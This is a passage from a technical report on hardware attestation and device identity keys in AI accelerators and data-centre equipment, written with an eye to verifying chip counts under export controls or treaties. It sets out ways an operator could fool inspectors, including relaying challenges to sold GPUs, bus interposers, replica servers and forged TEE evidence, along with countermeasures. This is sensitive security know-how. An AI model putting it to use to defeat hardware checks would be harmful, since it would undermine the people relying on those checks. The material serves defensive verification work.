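Once its own root is in place, the verifier runs the following checks. The main sequence comes from Gu and colleagues, and some of the individual tests come from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that NVIDIA's verifiers return.

1. **Certificate signatures.** The verifier checks each certificate against the one above it, up to the stored root.
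2. **Revocation.** It asks NVIDIA's certificate status service whether each certificate is still good. NVIDIA signs the replies, and they contain a nonce from the request, so an attacker can't replay an old "good" reply. A certificate on temporary hold produces a warning.
3. **The request for a report.** The verifier sends a fresh nonce to the GPU through the driver and receives the signed report.
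4. **Nonce.** It checks that the report contains the nonce it sent.
5. **Report signature.** It verifies the signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
6. **Firmware hash.** It checks that the firmware hash in the certificate chain matches the report.
7. **Measurements.** It compares the measurements in the report with NVIDIA's signed reference values.

The firmware-hash check catches an attack that the signature check misses. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in old firmware, steals that firmware's attestation key and signs a report listing the patched version. The signature would be valid, but the report would fail the hash check because the stolen key's certificate still lists the old firmware's hash.

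NVIDIA's remote service runs similar checks on one bundle containing the report, the certificates and the nonce. Nertney specifies a nonce of at least 128 random bits. The service stores each nonce for 24 hours with a hash of the device's public key, and rejects a second request with the same pair. Each server keeps this record only in its own memory, so the record would not stop someone from sending the same evidence to a different server. A customer who needs a fresh answer should choose the nonce and check that it appears in the result. NVIDIA's local verifier has an option for supplying a nonce.

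NVIDIA's verifier still needs NVIDIA's servers when it runs locally. It fetches revocation status and reference values from them, according to Intel (2026), whose attestation service can use the local verifier. Nertney says NVIDIA would provide options for sites with no network connection, but warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

### Sixty-four measurements

The report is a standard SPDM message sent in reply to a request for measurements. Gu and colleagues found that it holds 64 records, each listing the measurement's type, a size and a hash. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.

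According to the forum answer on the boot order, the chip stores the measurements in hardware registers that firmware can "extend". Extending a register usually means replacing its value with the hash of the old value and the new measurement combined. Later firmware can add to the record, but it can't restore an earlier value without resetting the chip.

The verifier looks up the driver and VBIOS versions and downloads a reference integrity manifest for each, which is a signed file of expected measurements. There are two files because NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS versions separately. These H100 manifests are in an XML format, though NVIDIA also publishes manifests in the CoRIM format.

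Each manifest has its own certificate chain, to which the verifier also adds a locally stored root. After checking the signatures and revocation status, the verifier checks that the manifests match the versions in the report and that they don't both set a value for the same record, which could leave it with two different expected hashes for one measurement. It then compares the records one by one. A record can have several permitted values, and any measurement that matches none of them means the GPU is not in the expected state.

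NVIDIA's remote service also applies a policy to the results. Nertney explains that the verifier's owner may already know about certain mismatches and decide to accept the GPU anyway. A customer who relies on someone else's verifier therefore needs to know its policy as well as its verdict.

If the GPU passes, the service puts the results into a signed token, using a signing certificate that lasts 24 hours. The customer checks the token, applies their own rules and switches the GPU to its "ready" state. In confidential mode, the GPU accepts computing jobs only once it is in that state.

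### Reading the result

NVIDIA calls the individual entries in the token claims, and version 3.0 of its list has 31 for each GPU. Many record whether one particular step succeeded, such as downloading a manifest or checking its signature. A few describe the GPU itself. Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. These are some of the entries for the first one:

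| Claim | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| hwmodel | GB100 | The hardware model |
| ueid | A 48-digit number beginning 837261 | An identifier for this GPU |
| oemid | 5703 | The firmware's manufacturer |
| secboot | true | Secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | disabled | The debugging facilities are off |
| measres | success | The measurements match the reference values |
| eat_nonce | 64 hexadecimal digits beginning dfd20f | The nonce for this request |

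NVIDIA's service found that a GB100 with a particular identifier had answered this request and had started only signed firmware, that its debugging tools were switched off, and that its state was on NVIDIA's approved list.

A customer's software should check the report's signature before relying on a "success" for the measurements, because anyone can copy the right hashes into a false report. NVIDIA therefore also provides one overall result for the whole request. With several GPUs, the software should still check the individual entries if it has special requirements, such as a minimum VBIOS version.

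A customer with sensitive data would want a separate rule for the debugging claim, to refuse any GPU with debugging enabled even if its certificates are valid. The H100 has a developer mode that encrypts traffic as usual but enables the performance counters, which confidential mode disables because they could reveal what a program is doing.

The ueid differs between the two GPUs in the sample, so it could help an inspector tell them apart. NVIDIA's list defines it only as "Universal Entity Id", with no description of how NVIDIA calculates it. The list has no claim for the device's public key, so someone who receives just the token has to trust NVIDIA's service to have filled in the right identifier. To compare the keys directly, an inspector would have to keep the original certificates.

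In the sample, the GPU's certificates have an expiry date of 31 December 9999, the value that means "never", while the certificates for the reference manifests expire in late 2027. NVIDIA can renew the manifest certificates on its own servers, but replacing a certificate in every GPU would be much harder.

### Which processor signs the report?

NVIDIA has given three different accounts of which processor handles attestation. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA assigned the job to the FSP in a 2023 conference talk but to SEC2 in its patents. In the forum answer, NVIDIA named the GSP, whose firmware has one partition for handling SPDM messages and another for signing them.

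Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA may have moved the function from one processor to another as the design evolved. They argue that the difference between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't matter for security, because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That seems right for a cloud customer, who has to trust all of these processors anyway.

Which processor can access each key affects how easily that key could leak. The GSP runs a large resource manager that constantly exchanges commands with the driver, which gives an attacker more opportunities than a processor that does little except security. If only SEC2 can read the identity key but the GSP signs reports, an attacker who took over the GSP might obtain the current attestation key without reaching the identity key. It isn't clear from public documents whether the H100 works this way, or whether the fused secret used to derive the attestation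 key is the identity key or a separate number.

NVIDIA seems unlikely to answer these questions soon. In a thread on the company's forum titled *About CE and SEC2*, a developer asked how SEC2 and the GPU's copy engines work together, and was told that these are internal names for parts of the chip and "we do not document these further".

### What changed with Blackwell

Intel's service now accepts both the H100 and the Blackwell B200, and the claims for both have the same form. NVIDIA's description of these claims is out of date. It lists Ampere and Hopper (the H100's generation) as the architectures that pass the architecture check, but the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample also pass.

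The boot process is less certain. Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP much as the FSP does. The Linux kernel documentation describes a boot led by the FSP on both Hopper and Blackwell that doesn't involve SEC2. Both could be correct, because the documentation covers nova-core, a newer open-source driver that may use only one of the available routes. The documentation also warns that its contents may change.

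An H100 can't read a CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and leaves it in a shared buffer for the GPU to collect. Blackwell should eventually support a method that lets the GPU access private memory directly, which would also change who checks the GPU. A trusted component on the processor's side would first check the GPU's identity and measurements, then pass the evidence to the CVM for a final decision. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for version 590 of the driver still list only the shared-buffer method for both generations. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for device authentication and encrypted connections.

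### What a passing result leaves out

A pass means that a key certified by NVIDIA signed a fresh report, that the verifier accepted the report's measurements, and that NVIDIA had not revoked the certificates. Despite the name, the "driver" measurements don't cover the kernel driver that runs on the computer. A developer discovered this when attestation still succeeded after they loaded a modified kernel driver. According to the reply on NVIDIA's forum, under *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the GPU firmware that the driver loads. A customer has to check the kernel driver through the processor, by attesting the CVM.

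This is a serious gap if the customer checks only the GPU, because the kernel driver holds the session's encryption keys. An altered driver could leak the keys to the machine's operator while the GPU still returned valid reports. Intel warns that attesting a GPU alone does not provide a complete confidential computing system.

Even with an approved driver, the connection has weaknesses that the report doesn't cover. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GSP but not the information about the queue. An operator could watch that information and might be able to make the GPU repeat or skip commands by changing it. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information too.

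Even if eight H100s all pass attestation, the traffic between them may not be private. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for this generation encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs, but for speed it leaves the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, according to an NVIDIA presentation that Gu and colleagues cite. An operator with equipment on those links might therefore read data that the customer thought was protected.

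NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threat model for the H100's confidential mode. Someone who opened a chip and read its identity key could sign reports elsewhere that pass every check above. Passing these checks also does not show where the GPU is or that it will do the customer's work, since an operator could submit a report from another genuine GPU.

Finally, NVIDIA supplies the reference values and keeps much of the firmware behind them secret. An outsider can confirm that an H100 is running firmware that NVIDIA has approved, but cannot practically inspect all of it for mistakes or hidden functions. A hospital that already trusts NVIDIA may accept this. A government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty would have to decide whether it trusts an American company to make the chips, certify their keys and set the reference values.

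## Which part of the machine the key identifies, at NVIDIA and other makers

A device identity key identifies the chip that holds it. The H100's key is in fuses on the GPU chip, so it identifies the GPU. Network cards, switches and small security chips in the same rack have their own keys, so a server has many identities, and a verifier has to know which part each key belongs to.

### The identities in one NVIDIA rack

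NVIDIA's GB200 racks contain two kinds of tray. Compute trays hold the CPUs, GPUs and network devices, according to NVIDIA's glossary, and switch trays hold the chips that connect the GPUs to one another.

A switch tray has no GPUs but has six identity keys. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists a TPM and five external roots of trust, separate security chips that each measure the firmware of a neighbouring component. NVIDIA provides a certificate chain for every key.

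| Where the key is | Neighbouring component | What the key's holder reports on |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust | Baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for managing the tray remotely | The BMC's firmware |
| External root of trust | FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits | The file that configures the circuits |
| External root of trust | The tray's CPU | The CPU's startup firmware |
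| Two external roots of trust | Two switch chips, one each | The switch firmware |
| TPM | The tray's CPU | Bootloaders and startup settings |

The two switch chips normally run the same firmware, so NVIDIA publishes one set of reference values for both, according to its *SPDM Reference Measurements*. A verifier therefore can't tell the switches apart by their measurements and has to compare the keys.

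A remote verifier communicates with the external roots of trust only through the BMC, which passes on their signed replies and a record of which component each one protects. That record is an ordinary entry in the BMC's management data, not part of the signed reply, so a BMC with altered firmware could match a good report to the wrong component. The verifier should also supply its own nonce, because the switch's command-line tool otherwise lets the BMC generate one.

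The TPM works separately. As the tray's CPU starts, its firmware adds measurements to registers in the TPM, which signs the register values with its own attestation key. An administrator can download that key's certificate through the tray's operating system, but not through the BMC. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) gives reference values for only two of the eight registers, those covering the core firmware and the secure-boot settings. The register for the bootloaders has none, so a verifier would have to record a known good value and compare later reports with it.

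The TPM's key identifies the TPM and, indirectly, the board it is soldered to. If someone replaced both switch chips, the TPM would keep signing valid reports with the same key, because its measurements cover only what the CPU loads.

### BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7

BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, shows how NVIDIA applies DICE. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, numbered from the top:

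1. **L1 to L3** come inside the firmware image. Every card with the same image has the same three, so they can't identify a particular card.
2. **L4** is specific to the card. NVIDIA writes it during production and stores it in write-protected memory.
3. **L5** is new at each start. The card's root of trust and its privileged code generate it, and it contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware.
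4. **L6** is also new at each start and contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. Its private key signs the card's reports.

L5 and L6 exist only in volatile memory, so they disappear when the power goes off. Updating the first changeable firmware changes the hash in L5, and updating the later firmware changes the hash in L6, but neither update changes L4. The design therefore resembles Google's version of DICE, in which the certified key doesn't depend on any changeable firmware. An inspector who wants to recognise the card should record the public key in L4.

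ConnectX-7, another network card, has the same arrangement for L1 to L4 but generates three certificates at startup, so its chain ends at L7. NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates* says the hashes in both L6 and L7 cover runtime firmware, which suggests that this firmware loads in two stages. The newer ConnectX-9's chain ends at L6 again, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*.

The extra certificate could easily cause an inspector's software to record the wrong one. Software that always recorded the certificate two places above the last would correctly pick L4 on a BlueField-3 but wrongly pick L5 on a ConnectX-7. An update to the ConnectX-7's first changeable firmware would then look like a new card.

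BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 follow an early draft of the DICE rules and put each hash in a certificate field that the Trusted Computing Group reserves for a different record. ConnectX-9 uses another field number. A verifier written strictly to the standard might misread the older cards' certificates.

All three cards keep NVIDIA's chain in the first of several certificate slots and let customers install their own chains in the others. A data-centre operator can use its own chains to recognise its cards without relying on NVIDIA's CA. An outside inspector would still want NVIDIA's chain, because the operator controls the other slots. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) specifies that the external roots of trust in the switch tray accept only NVIDIA's certificates.

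### When the key is in a companion chip

A root of trust can be inside the device it attests or outside it, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* allows for both. A key on the compute chip ties the identity to that chip unless someone extracts the key, but if the key is in a companion chip, someone with soldering equipment can transfer the identity by moving the companion to another board.

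Suppose an inspector records the key of a switch chip's external root of trust, a separate security chip beside it. The operator then sells the switch chip and solders the security chip beside another switch chip of the same model. The new switch chip uses the same firmware, so the next report contains the recorded key and the approved measurements and passes every check. Conversely, if a technician replaces a faulty security chip, the key changes, and the inspector could wrongly conclude that the switch chip was replaced.

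The H100 avoids this problem because its device identity key is on the GPU, so moving the Microchip security chip from one H100 board to another would not move the GPU's identity. *SoK*, a survey of protected computing on accelerators by Wang, Huang and colleagues, also places the H100's root of trust on the accelerator.

A companion chip has a second weakness, because it reads the processor's firmware over wires on the board, usually a simple, fairly slow connection called an SPI bus. An attacker can insert a small device, called an interposer, that sends the approved firmware to the companion chip and different firmware to the processor. The companion chip then signs an accurate report about firmware that the processor isn't running.

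According to the Open Compute Project's specification for Caliptra, this attack is possible for "physical adversaries with reasonable skill". Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) warns that attackers can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the bus. Both recommend putting a root of trust inside the chip, where an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connection.

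### Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project behind Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, in 2022 (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*). Its circuit design and firmware are public, which is unusual in this field. Wang and colleagues found public source code for only 12 of the 51 accelerator designs they surveyed. The Open Compute Project estimates that Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and can start and generate its DICE chain in under 200 milliseconds.

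Caliptra has a sequence of keys, each of which certifies the next:

- The initial identity key (IDevID) comes from the unique device secret. Only Caliptra's ROM can use it, and the chipmaker's CA certifies it.
- The local identity key (LDevID) also depends on the random bits that an owner can burn into the fuses.
- The first alias key depends on the first changeable firmware and on the chip's security state, such as whether debugging is on.
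- The second alias key depends on the firmware that runs after that.

An inspector who wants to recognise the chip for years should record the IDevID public key, because the owner can change the LDevID by burning more bits. Caliptra can also derive keys for other parts of the processor, for example to sign SPDM reports.

The key identifies the chip that contains Caliptra, but Caliptra doesn't always measure that chip's firmware itself. In passive mode, the processor's own ROM measures its early firmware and sends the results to Caliptra. Caliptra signs them without checking the firmware, so a verifier also has to trust the processor's ROM. In subsystem mode, added in version 2, Caliptra authorises the processor's firmware before it runs. A verifier therefore needs to know which mode the chipmaker chose.

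Caliptra 2.0 also added protection against quantum computers. *Caliptra* (2025), from the CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the code, dates this version to April 2025. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an elliptic-curve private key from the public key, which would let an attacker forge a chip's reports without touching the chip. Each certificate in Caliptra 2 therefore carries two signatures, one using a 384-bit elliptic curve and the other using ML-DSA-87, a standard algorithm designed to resist quantum attacks. If the verifier checks both signatures, an attacker would have to break both.

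The H100's identity key and the keys in NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray use 384-bit elliptic curves, with no post-quantum signature alongside. The lack of a post-quantum signature matters particularly for identity keys, because a chip may stay in service for many years and its maker can't easily replace the key.

Engineers are also working on ways to give chips new identities after they leave the factory. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a talk by Google and AMD engineers, planned for an Open Compute Project meeting in October 2026, on a standard way for data-centre operators and their customers to install their own identity certificates. A device would generate a new key pair and sign the certificate request with its existing identity, to prove that the new key belongs to the same device. An inspector might be able to use the same method.

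The other talk, by Microsoft engineers, was to introduce a way to refresh a chip's whole certificate chain, with each new identity cryptographically isolated from the last. That would limit the damage from a leaked key, but an inspector who had recorded the old key would need separate evidence that it was the same chip after the refresh.

It is hard to find out which accelerators contain Caliptra. The Open Compute Project's specification calls it a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning the companies have committed to building it into those product lines. This doesn't identify any accelerator model. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no products. A customer therefore can't assume that an accelerator contains Caliptra just because its maker helped found the project.

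### AMD Instinct

AMD advertises device identities for its Instinct accelerators but gives few details. In a 2025 datasheet for the MI350X, AMD lists "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which it says verifies that the GPU is authentic. For Helios, a rack with 72 of the newer MI455X GPUs, AMD (2026) instead promises "device-level DICE identity and attestation".

The change of wording could be important because a platform-level key might identify a board or server, while a device-level key should identify each GPU. Neither brochure defines the terms, describes the certificates or explains how a customer would check them, so it isn't clear whether AMD changed the design or only the description.

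The location of the MI455X's root of trust is clearer, because AMD's white paper on the CDNA 5 architecture places it on the GPU. The paper also says the root of trust supports SPDM, the protocol NVIDIA uses. The MI455X has eight compute chips and 12 stacks of memory in one package. A key inside the package still works well as an identity for the whole GPU, because separating these parts would be much harder than unsoldering a security chip from a board.

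AMD publishes far more about its server CPUs. According to a wiki page from the IETF, an internet standards body, AMD runs an online service that provides a certificate for each individual processor at each firmware level, along with the certificates up to AMD's root. Anyone can use these certificates to check a report from the CPU. Neither Instinct brochure mentions an equivalent service for the GPUs.

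### Google's TPUs and the Titan chip

Google designs its own accelerators (TPUs) and its own security chip (Titan). Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes Titan as a separate chip that Google can pair with a CPU, a BMC or a machine-learning accelerator. Titan sits between that processor and the flash memory holding its startup firmware, and keeps the processor switched off until it has checked the firmware.

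Each Titan chip generates its own secret and derives its keys from that secret. Google keeps a database of the chips' public keys, and its systems check a machine's Titan against the database when the machine joins the network. This lets Google recognise its own machines, but an outside inspector would need Google to provide the database entry or some other way to verify the key.

Titan's key identifies the Titan chip, so it has the weaknesses of a companion chip. Google Cloud says its newer designs counter interposers with roots of trust built into the processors. In describing its Titanium architecture, it says Caliptra does this and lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs as the kinds of chip Caliptra protects, but that doesn't mean every current TPU contains Caliptra.

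Google extended Titanium to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, for a service that processes users' private data (InfoQ, 2025). Google's simplified diagram of the service shows Titan as the security component with the TPU servers. Google starts these servers only after they pass attestation. The public evidence is therefore stronger for an identity attached to the TPU's board than for one inside the TPU.

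Google's servers can also combine identities from several companies. Google Cloud describes a system that uses Intel CPUs, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and Titan for the platform. A verifier checking such a server might have to trust three makers, and a valid signature from one chip would not identify the other two.

### Huawei Ascend

None of the designs above applies to Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which an agreement on AI computing that included China would probably have to cover. Huawei is not a founder of Caliptra, but Ascend chips may still have identity keys. Before relying on such a key, an inspector would need Huawei to specify whether it is on the compute chip or a companion chip, and how someone outside the company could check its certificate. If the certificate chain ended at a root that Huawei controlled, an American inspector would have to trust Huawei, just as a Chinese inspector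 would have to trust NVIDIA.

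## Whether the key reveals a swapped chip

Whether a device identity key exposes a swapped chip depends on what the operator puts in the chip's place and what the verifier compares the chip's report with. If no GPU's key ever leaves its chip and NVIDIA certifies only real GPUs, a valid report always comes from a real NVIDIA GPU. An operator can still swap chips in several ways that leave every signature valid.

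### Fakes with no key

A fake without a certified key is the easiest to catch, as long as someone challenges it. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in during an inspection for machines that had already gone to China.

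Replicas like these can pass an inspection that compares serial numbers, but they would fail a cryptographic challenge because a server that doesn't work can't sign a nonce. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend simpler precautions, which are for inspectors to test that the equipment works, check the stickers for tampering, and compare the credentials of the people they meet with a list sent in advance.

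The verifier also needs a rule for missing replies. An operator can claim that the server is broken, switched off for maintenance or on a closed network. If the verifier always accepts such excuses, the operator can pass off a fake chip as a broken one. One workable rule would be to tolerate a few failures and require the operator to hand over any board that still doesn't reply.

### Genuine chips that are not on the list

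If an operator swaps one H100 for another, the ordinary check still passes, because the procedure Gu and colleagues documented never compares the GPU's key with an expected one.

Checking that each report comes from a genuine product doesn't show how many chips an operator has. An operator with a single H100 could send it 1,000 challenges in turn and return 1,000 valid reports, each with the right nonce.

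To catch this kind of swap, the verifier needs a list of expected identities. A registered chip is a GPU whose public key an inspector has put on the list. The list should contain identity keys, not attestation keys. The scheme for registering server processors in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) similarly records a permanent identifier for each processor, because the processors' attestation keys change with every security update.

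The verifier has to compare the list of registered keys with the chips' replies in both directions. An unknown key means that an unregistered chip is present. A listed key that never appears means that a registered chip is missing, broken or switched off. An honest repair that swaps a chip produces both an unknown key and a missing one, so the operator should report repairs in advance and hand over the old chip. Otherwise, the operator could sell a GPU and claim that it was replaced under warranty.

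The list must also be correct from the start. If the operator writes it, it could include the keys of GPUs that were never in the building. An inspector can avoid this by recording the keys in person, or by getting them from the manufacturer and checking them against the GPUs on the first visit.

### A registered chip on a different board

If a technician moves a registered H100 to another circuit board, its key moves with it and the identity check passes. This is the right result for someone counting GPUs, since the same GPU is still there. It would mislead someone who thought the key identified the board or the server. To track those as well, the verifier has to register other parts, such as the server's TPM. (A key in a companion chip would stay on the old board.)

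Scrapping is the riskier case because an operator could report a board as destroyed, show an inspector the wreck and mount the registered GPU on a new board. If the inspector then deleted the key from the list, a working GPU would disappear from the records. The inspector should ask for the GPU itself and treat any later reply signed with its key as a violation.

### A thousand chips, a hundred of them swapped

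In the earlier example, a company imported 1,000 H100s, sold 100 of them abroad and replaced them with 100 other genuine H100s. This time, the inspector registered all 1,000 keys on the first visit. The next table shows what three checks would find, first when every GPU responds directly and then when the operator uses a relay.

| Check | Every GPU answers for itself | The replacements' challenges go to the sold GPUs |
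|---|---|---|
| Counting the boards | 1,000 present | 1,000 present |
| Genuine product | 1,000 pass | 1,000 pass |
| Identity list | 900 match, 100 don't | 1,000 match |

Without a relay, the identity list flags 100 GPUs. Their keys are unknown, and 100 registered keys are missing.

The operator sets up the relay by installing software on the replacements' servers. The software forwards each nonce over the internet to one of the sold GPUs, which signs it and sends back its report. The software passes the report to the inspector, who sees a registered key's signature over a fresh nonce and has no reason to suspect a swap.

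The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the report is new. The report also contains nothing false, since it doesn't include a location. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips over mobile networks, describes existing methods as attesting "who a chip is rather than where".

No GPU can sign with another's key, so a relay works only if all 100 sold GPUs are available whenever the inspector sends a challenge. The buyer has to keep them powered, connected and running approved firmware. If the inspector challenges all 1,000 keys at the same moment and receives a reply for each, then 1,000 registered GPUs still exist and the operator can reach them. That would be useful under an agreement that limits the total number of GPUs, but it doesn't help an export authority that needs to know which country they are in.

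An inspector on site can defeat the relay by plugging boards into their own computer with no network connection, so that a replacement can't get its answers from another chip. The inspector can test a random sample instead of every board. If 100 of the 1,000 boards are replacements, a sample of 30 will include at least one about 96% of the time.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a version without a visit, in which the authority asks the owner at short notice to send back particular chips. They rate it as highly effective, although nobody yet uses it for export controls. The short notice is important because an operator with a few weeks might borrow back a GPU it had sold.

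### Registered chips that sign while others compute

An operator could also keep all 1,000 registered GPUs and install 500 unregistered ones in another room. Every registered GPU would answer challenges correctly and from the right place, so the identity list would match without any relay. The inspector would miss the other 500 because nobody had challenged them. The registered GPUs could sit idle between challenges while the unregistered ones trained a model.

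An outside inspector cannot use the encrypted session that protects a customer in this case, and needs to search for undeclared hardware or obtain evidence about the work itself.

Repeating part of a computation to check the result would not be enough to reveal a swapped chip, because an unregistered H100 can do the same arithmetic as a registered one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that such methods test whether the result is correct, not which die produced it.

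### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that included passing off a remote GPU's report as a local one. They named it after the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor. CVMs run in one kind of TEE.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The researchers obtained the key that Intel certifies for an individual server, on machines with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. This key does for an Intel processor what the device identity key does for an H100. Anyone who has it can certify new attestation keys and sign reports about CVMs that don't exist.

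The researchers then tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in Intel CVMs, optionally with NVIDIA GPUs. They used the stolen Intel key to forge the CVM's report. For the GPU, they submitted a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, and the software accepted it as local. Two applications, a chat interface for a language model and a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

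The GPU's signature and certificates were genuine, but the claim that the GPU belonged to the machine being checked was false. The researchers did not extract a key from any GPU. Goodin (2025) quotes them as writing that "we don't even own a GPU to begin with" in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

Goodin explains that the borrowed report worked because NVIDIA's reports don't identify the CVM that is using the GPU. Normally the approved driver in the CVM links the two through its encrypted session with the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected cloud software, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" in this arrangement. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's evidence, nothing else connected the GPU to the server.

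This is strong evidence that a GPU report alone doesn't show which machine the GPU is in, because the false report got through a complete, working system. The attacker needs physical access to a server, so the result doesn't show that a remote hacker could do the same. The researchers attacked their own copies of the services, not the live networks. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, they demonstrated a different attack, which recovered signing keys from a program inside a CVM.

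Intel and AMD don't consider the attack a flaw they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and that such physical attacks remain out of scope. Intel had indicated to the researchers that a microcode update couldn't repair the memory encryption. An Intel spokesman told Ars Technica that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in the cost of owning the machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigations. NVIDIA told Ars Technica that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

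These replies are reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, whose data centres have guards and strict access rules. They don't help an inspector, because the operator under inspection owns the building and can open any server in it. The attacks have also become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reported forging Intel attestation evidence with a device whose parts cost $159.

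### One report for the CPU and the GPU

Composite attestation combines the evidence from several chips into one result. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the Intel processor's signed report, so that one signature covers both. The system also requires all later requests from a confidential virtual machine (CVM) to come from the same IP address, which is meant to make it harder to copy the CVM's disk and start it on another machine.

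The protection depends on how the software in the CVM obtained the GPU's report. If it fetched the report through its own encrypted session with the GPU, then the GPU that signed the report is the one that will receive the data. If it accepted whatever report the server's operator supplied, the processor's signature shows only that the CVM received that report. An operator with a stolen Intel key could bypass the CVM and sign a joint report containing a report from another GPU. The IP address rule adds little against an operator who controls the network, because they can route traffic from another building through the same address.

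Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for the results of such checks on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They say in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) that successful verification prevents the substitution of components. An optional entry records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft doesn't specify what test a verifier should run before writing "true".

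The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after setup and that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. The cloud company therefore has to block anyone from plugging in another GPU, and the result is valid only for the moment when the verifier collected the evidence. Companies normally use direct links to train large models across many GPUs, so the format doesn't yet suit that work. The May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November.

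Even with a perfect joint report, the verifier would still need the identity list. If the operator swapped a whole server for another of the same model, the new CPU and GPU would be properly connected to each other and would pass. To detect the swap, the verifier would have to compare at least one of their identities with the list.

Customers face a similar problem with their own connection to the CVM. "Attested TLS" protocols tie attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of doing this, and none prevented a relay in which the customer checks one server and then encrypts data to a malicious one. The affected products included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The protocols focus on which software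 a server runs, so they can't distinguish two servers that run the same software.

### Tying a machine to a known data centre

Chuang and colleagues mention two defences that some operators adopted after the disclosure: evidence that a machine is in a secure data centre, and a list of approved processors. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" to mean any cryptographic proof that a protected program is running on a known provider's hardware.

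Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) provides such a proof by combining the CVM's report with a report from the server's TPM. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, rely on the processor's maker to certify the key behind the CVM's report, and on the data-centre company to certify the TPM. The verifier then looks for several connections between the two reports:

- The CVM's report contains a hash of the TPM's attestation key, so an operator can't substitute a report from another machine's TPM.
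- Both reports contain measurements of the same startup software, and these must agree.
- The TPM's attestation key works only if the server has started the expected host software.
- Both reports answer fresh challenges within a time limit, which exposes long detours.

Rezabek and colleagues proved in a formal model that the design resists relays, and built a version on Intel servers in Google Cloud. The design does not yet work fully with AMD's CVMs, which have no equivalent of Intel's registers for recording software that loads after launch. It is also fairly slow. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one.

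Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are simpler. The data-centre company collects an identifier from each of its processors and signs a statement that it owns the processor. The processor includes the same identifier in its attestation evidence, and the verifier checks that the two match. This requires no TPM, but it doesn't check the software that manages the virtual machines, as DCEA can.

TEE Anchor extends the idea to processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and lets any organisation sign for its own machines. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel servers. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no suitable hardware was available. If an attacker relays a report from a machine that isn't on the organisation's list, the identifiers don't match. A stolen Intel key doesn't help the attacker, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the identifier of the server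 it came from.

What a customer can check depends on the cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, compares three of them. Microsoft and Amazon sign statements that a protected machine is running on their hardware. Google had no such statement for its Intel and AMD CVMs when the essay appeared, although it was reportedly working on one. The author could therefore run Google's published firmware on a computer at home and get an Intel report that looked as if it came from Google's data centre.

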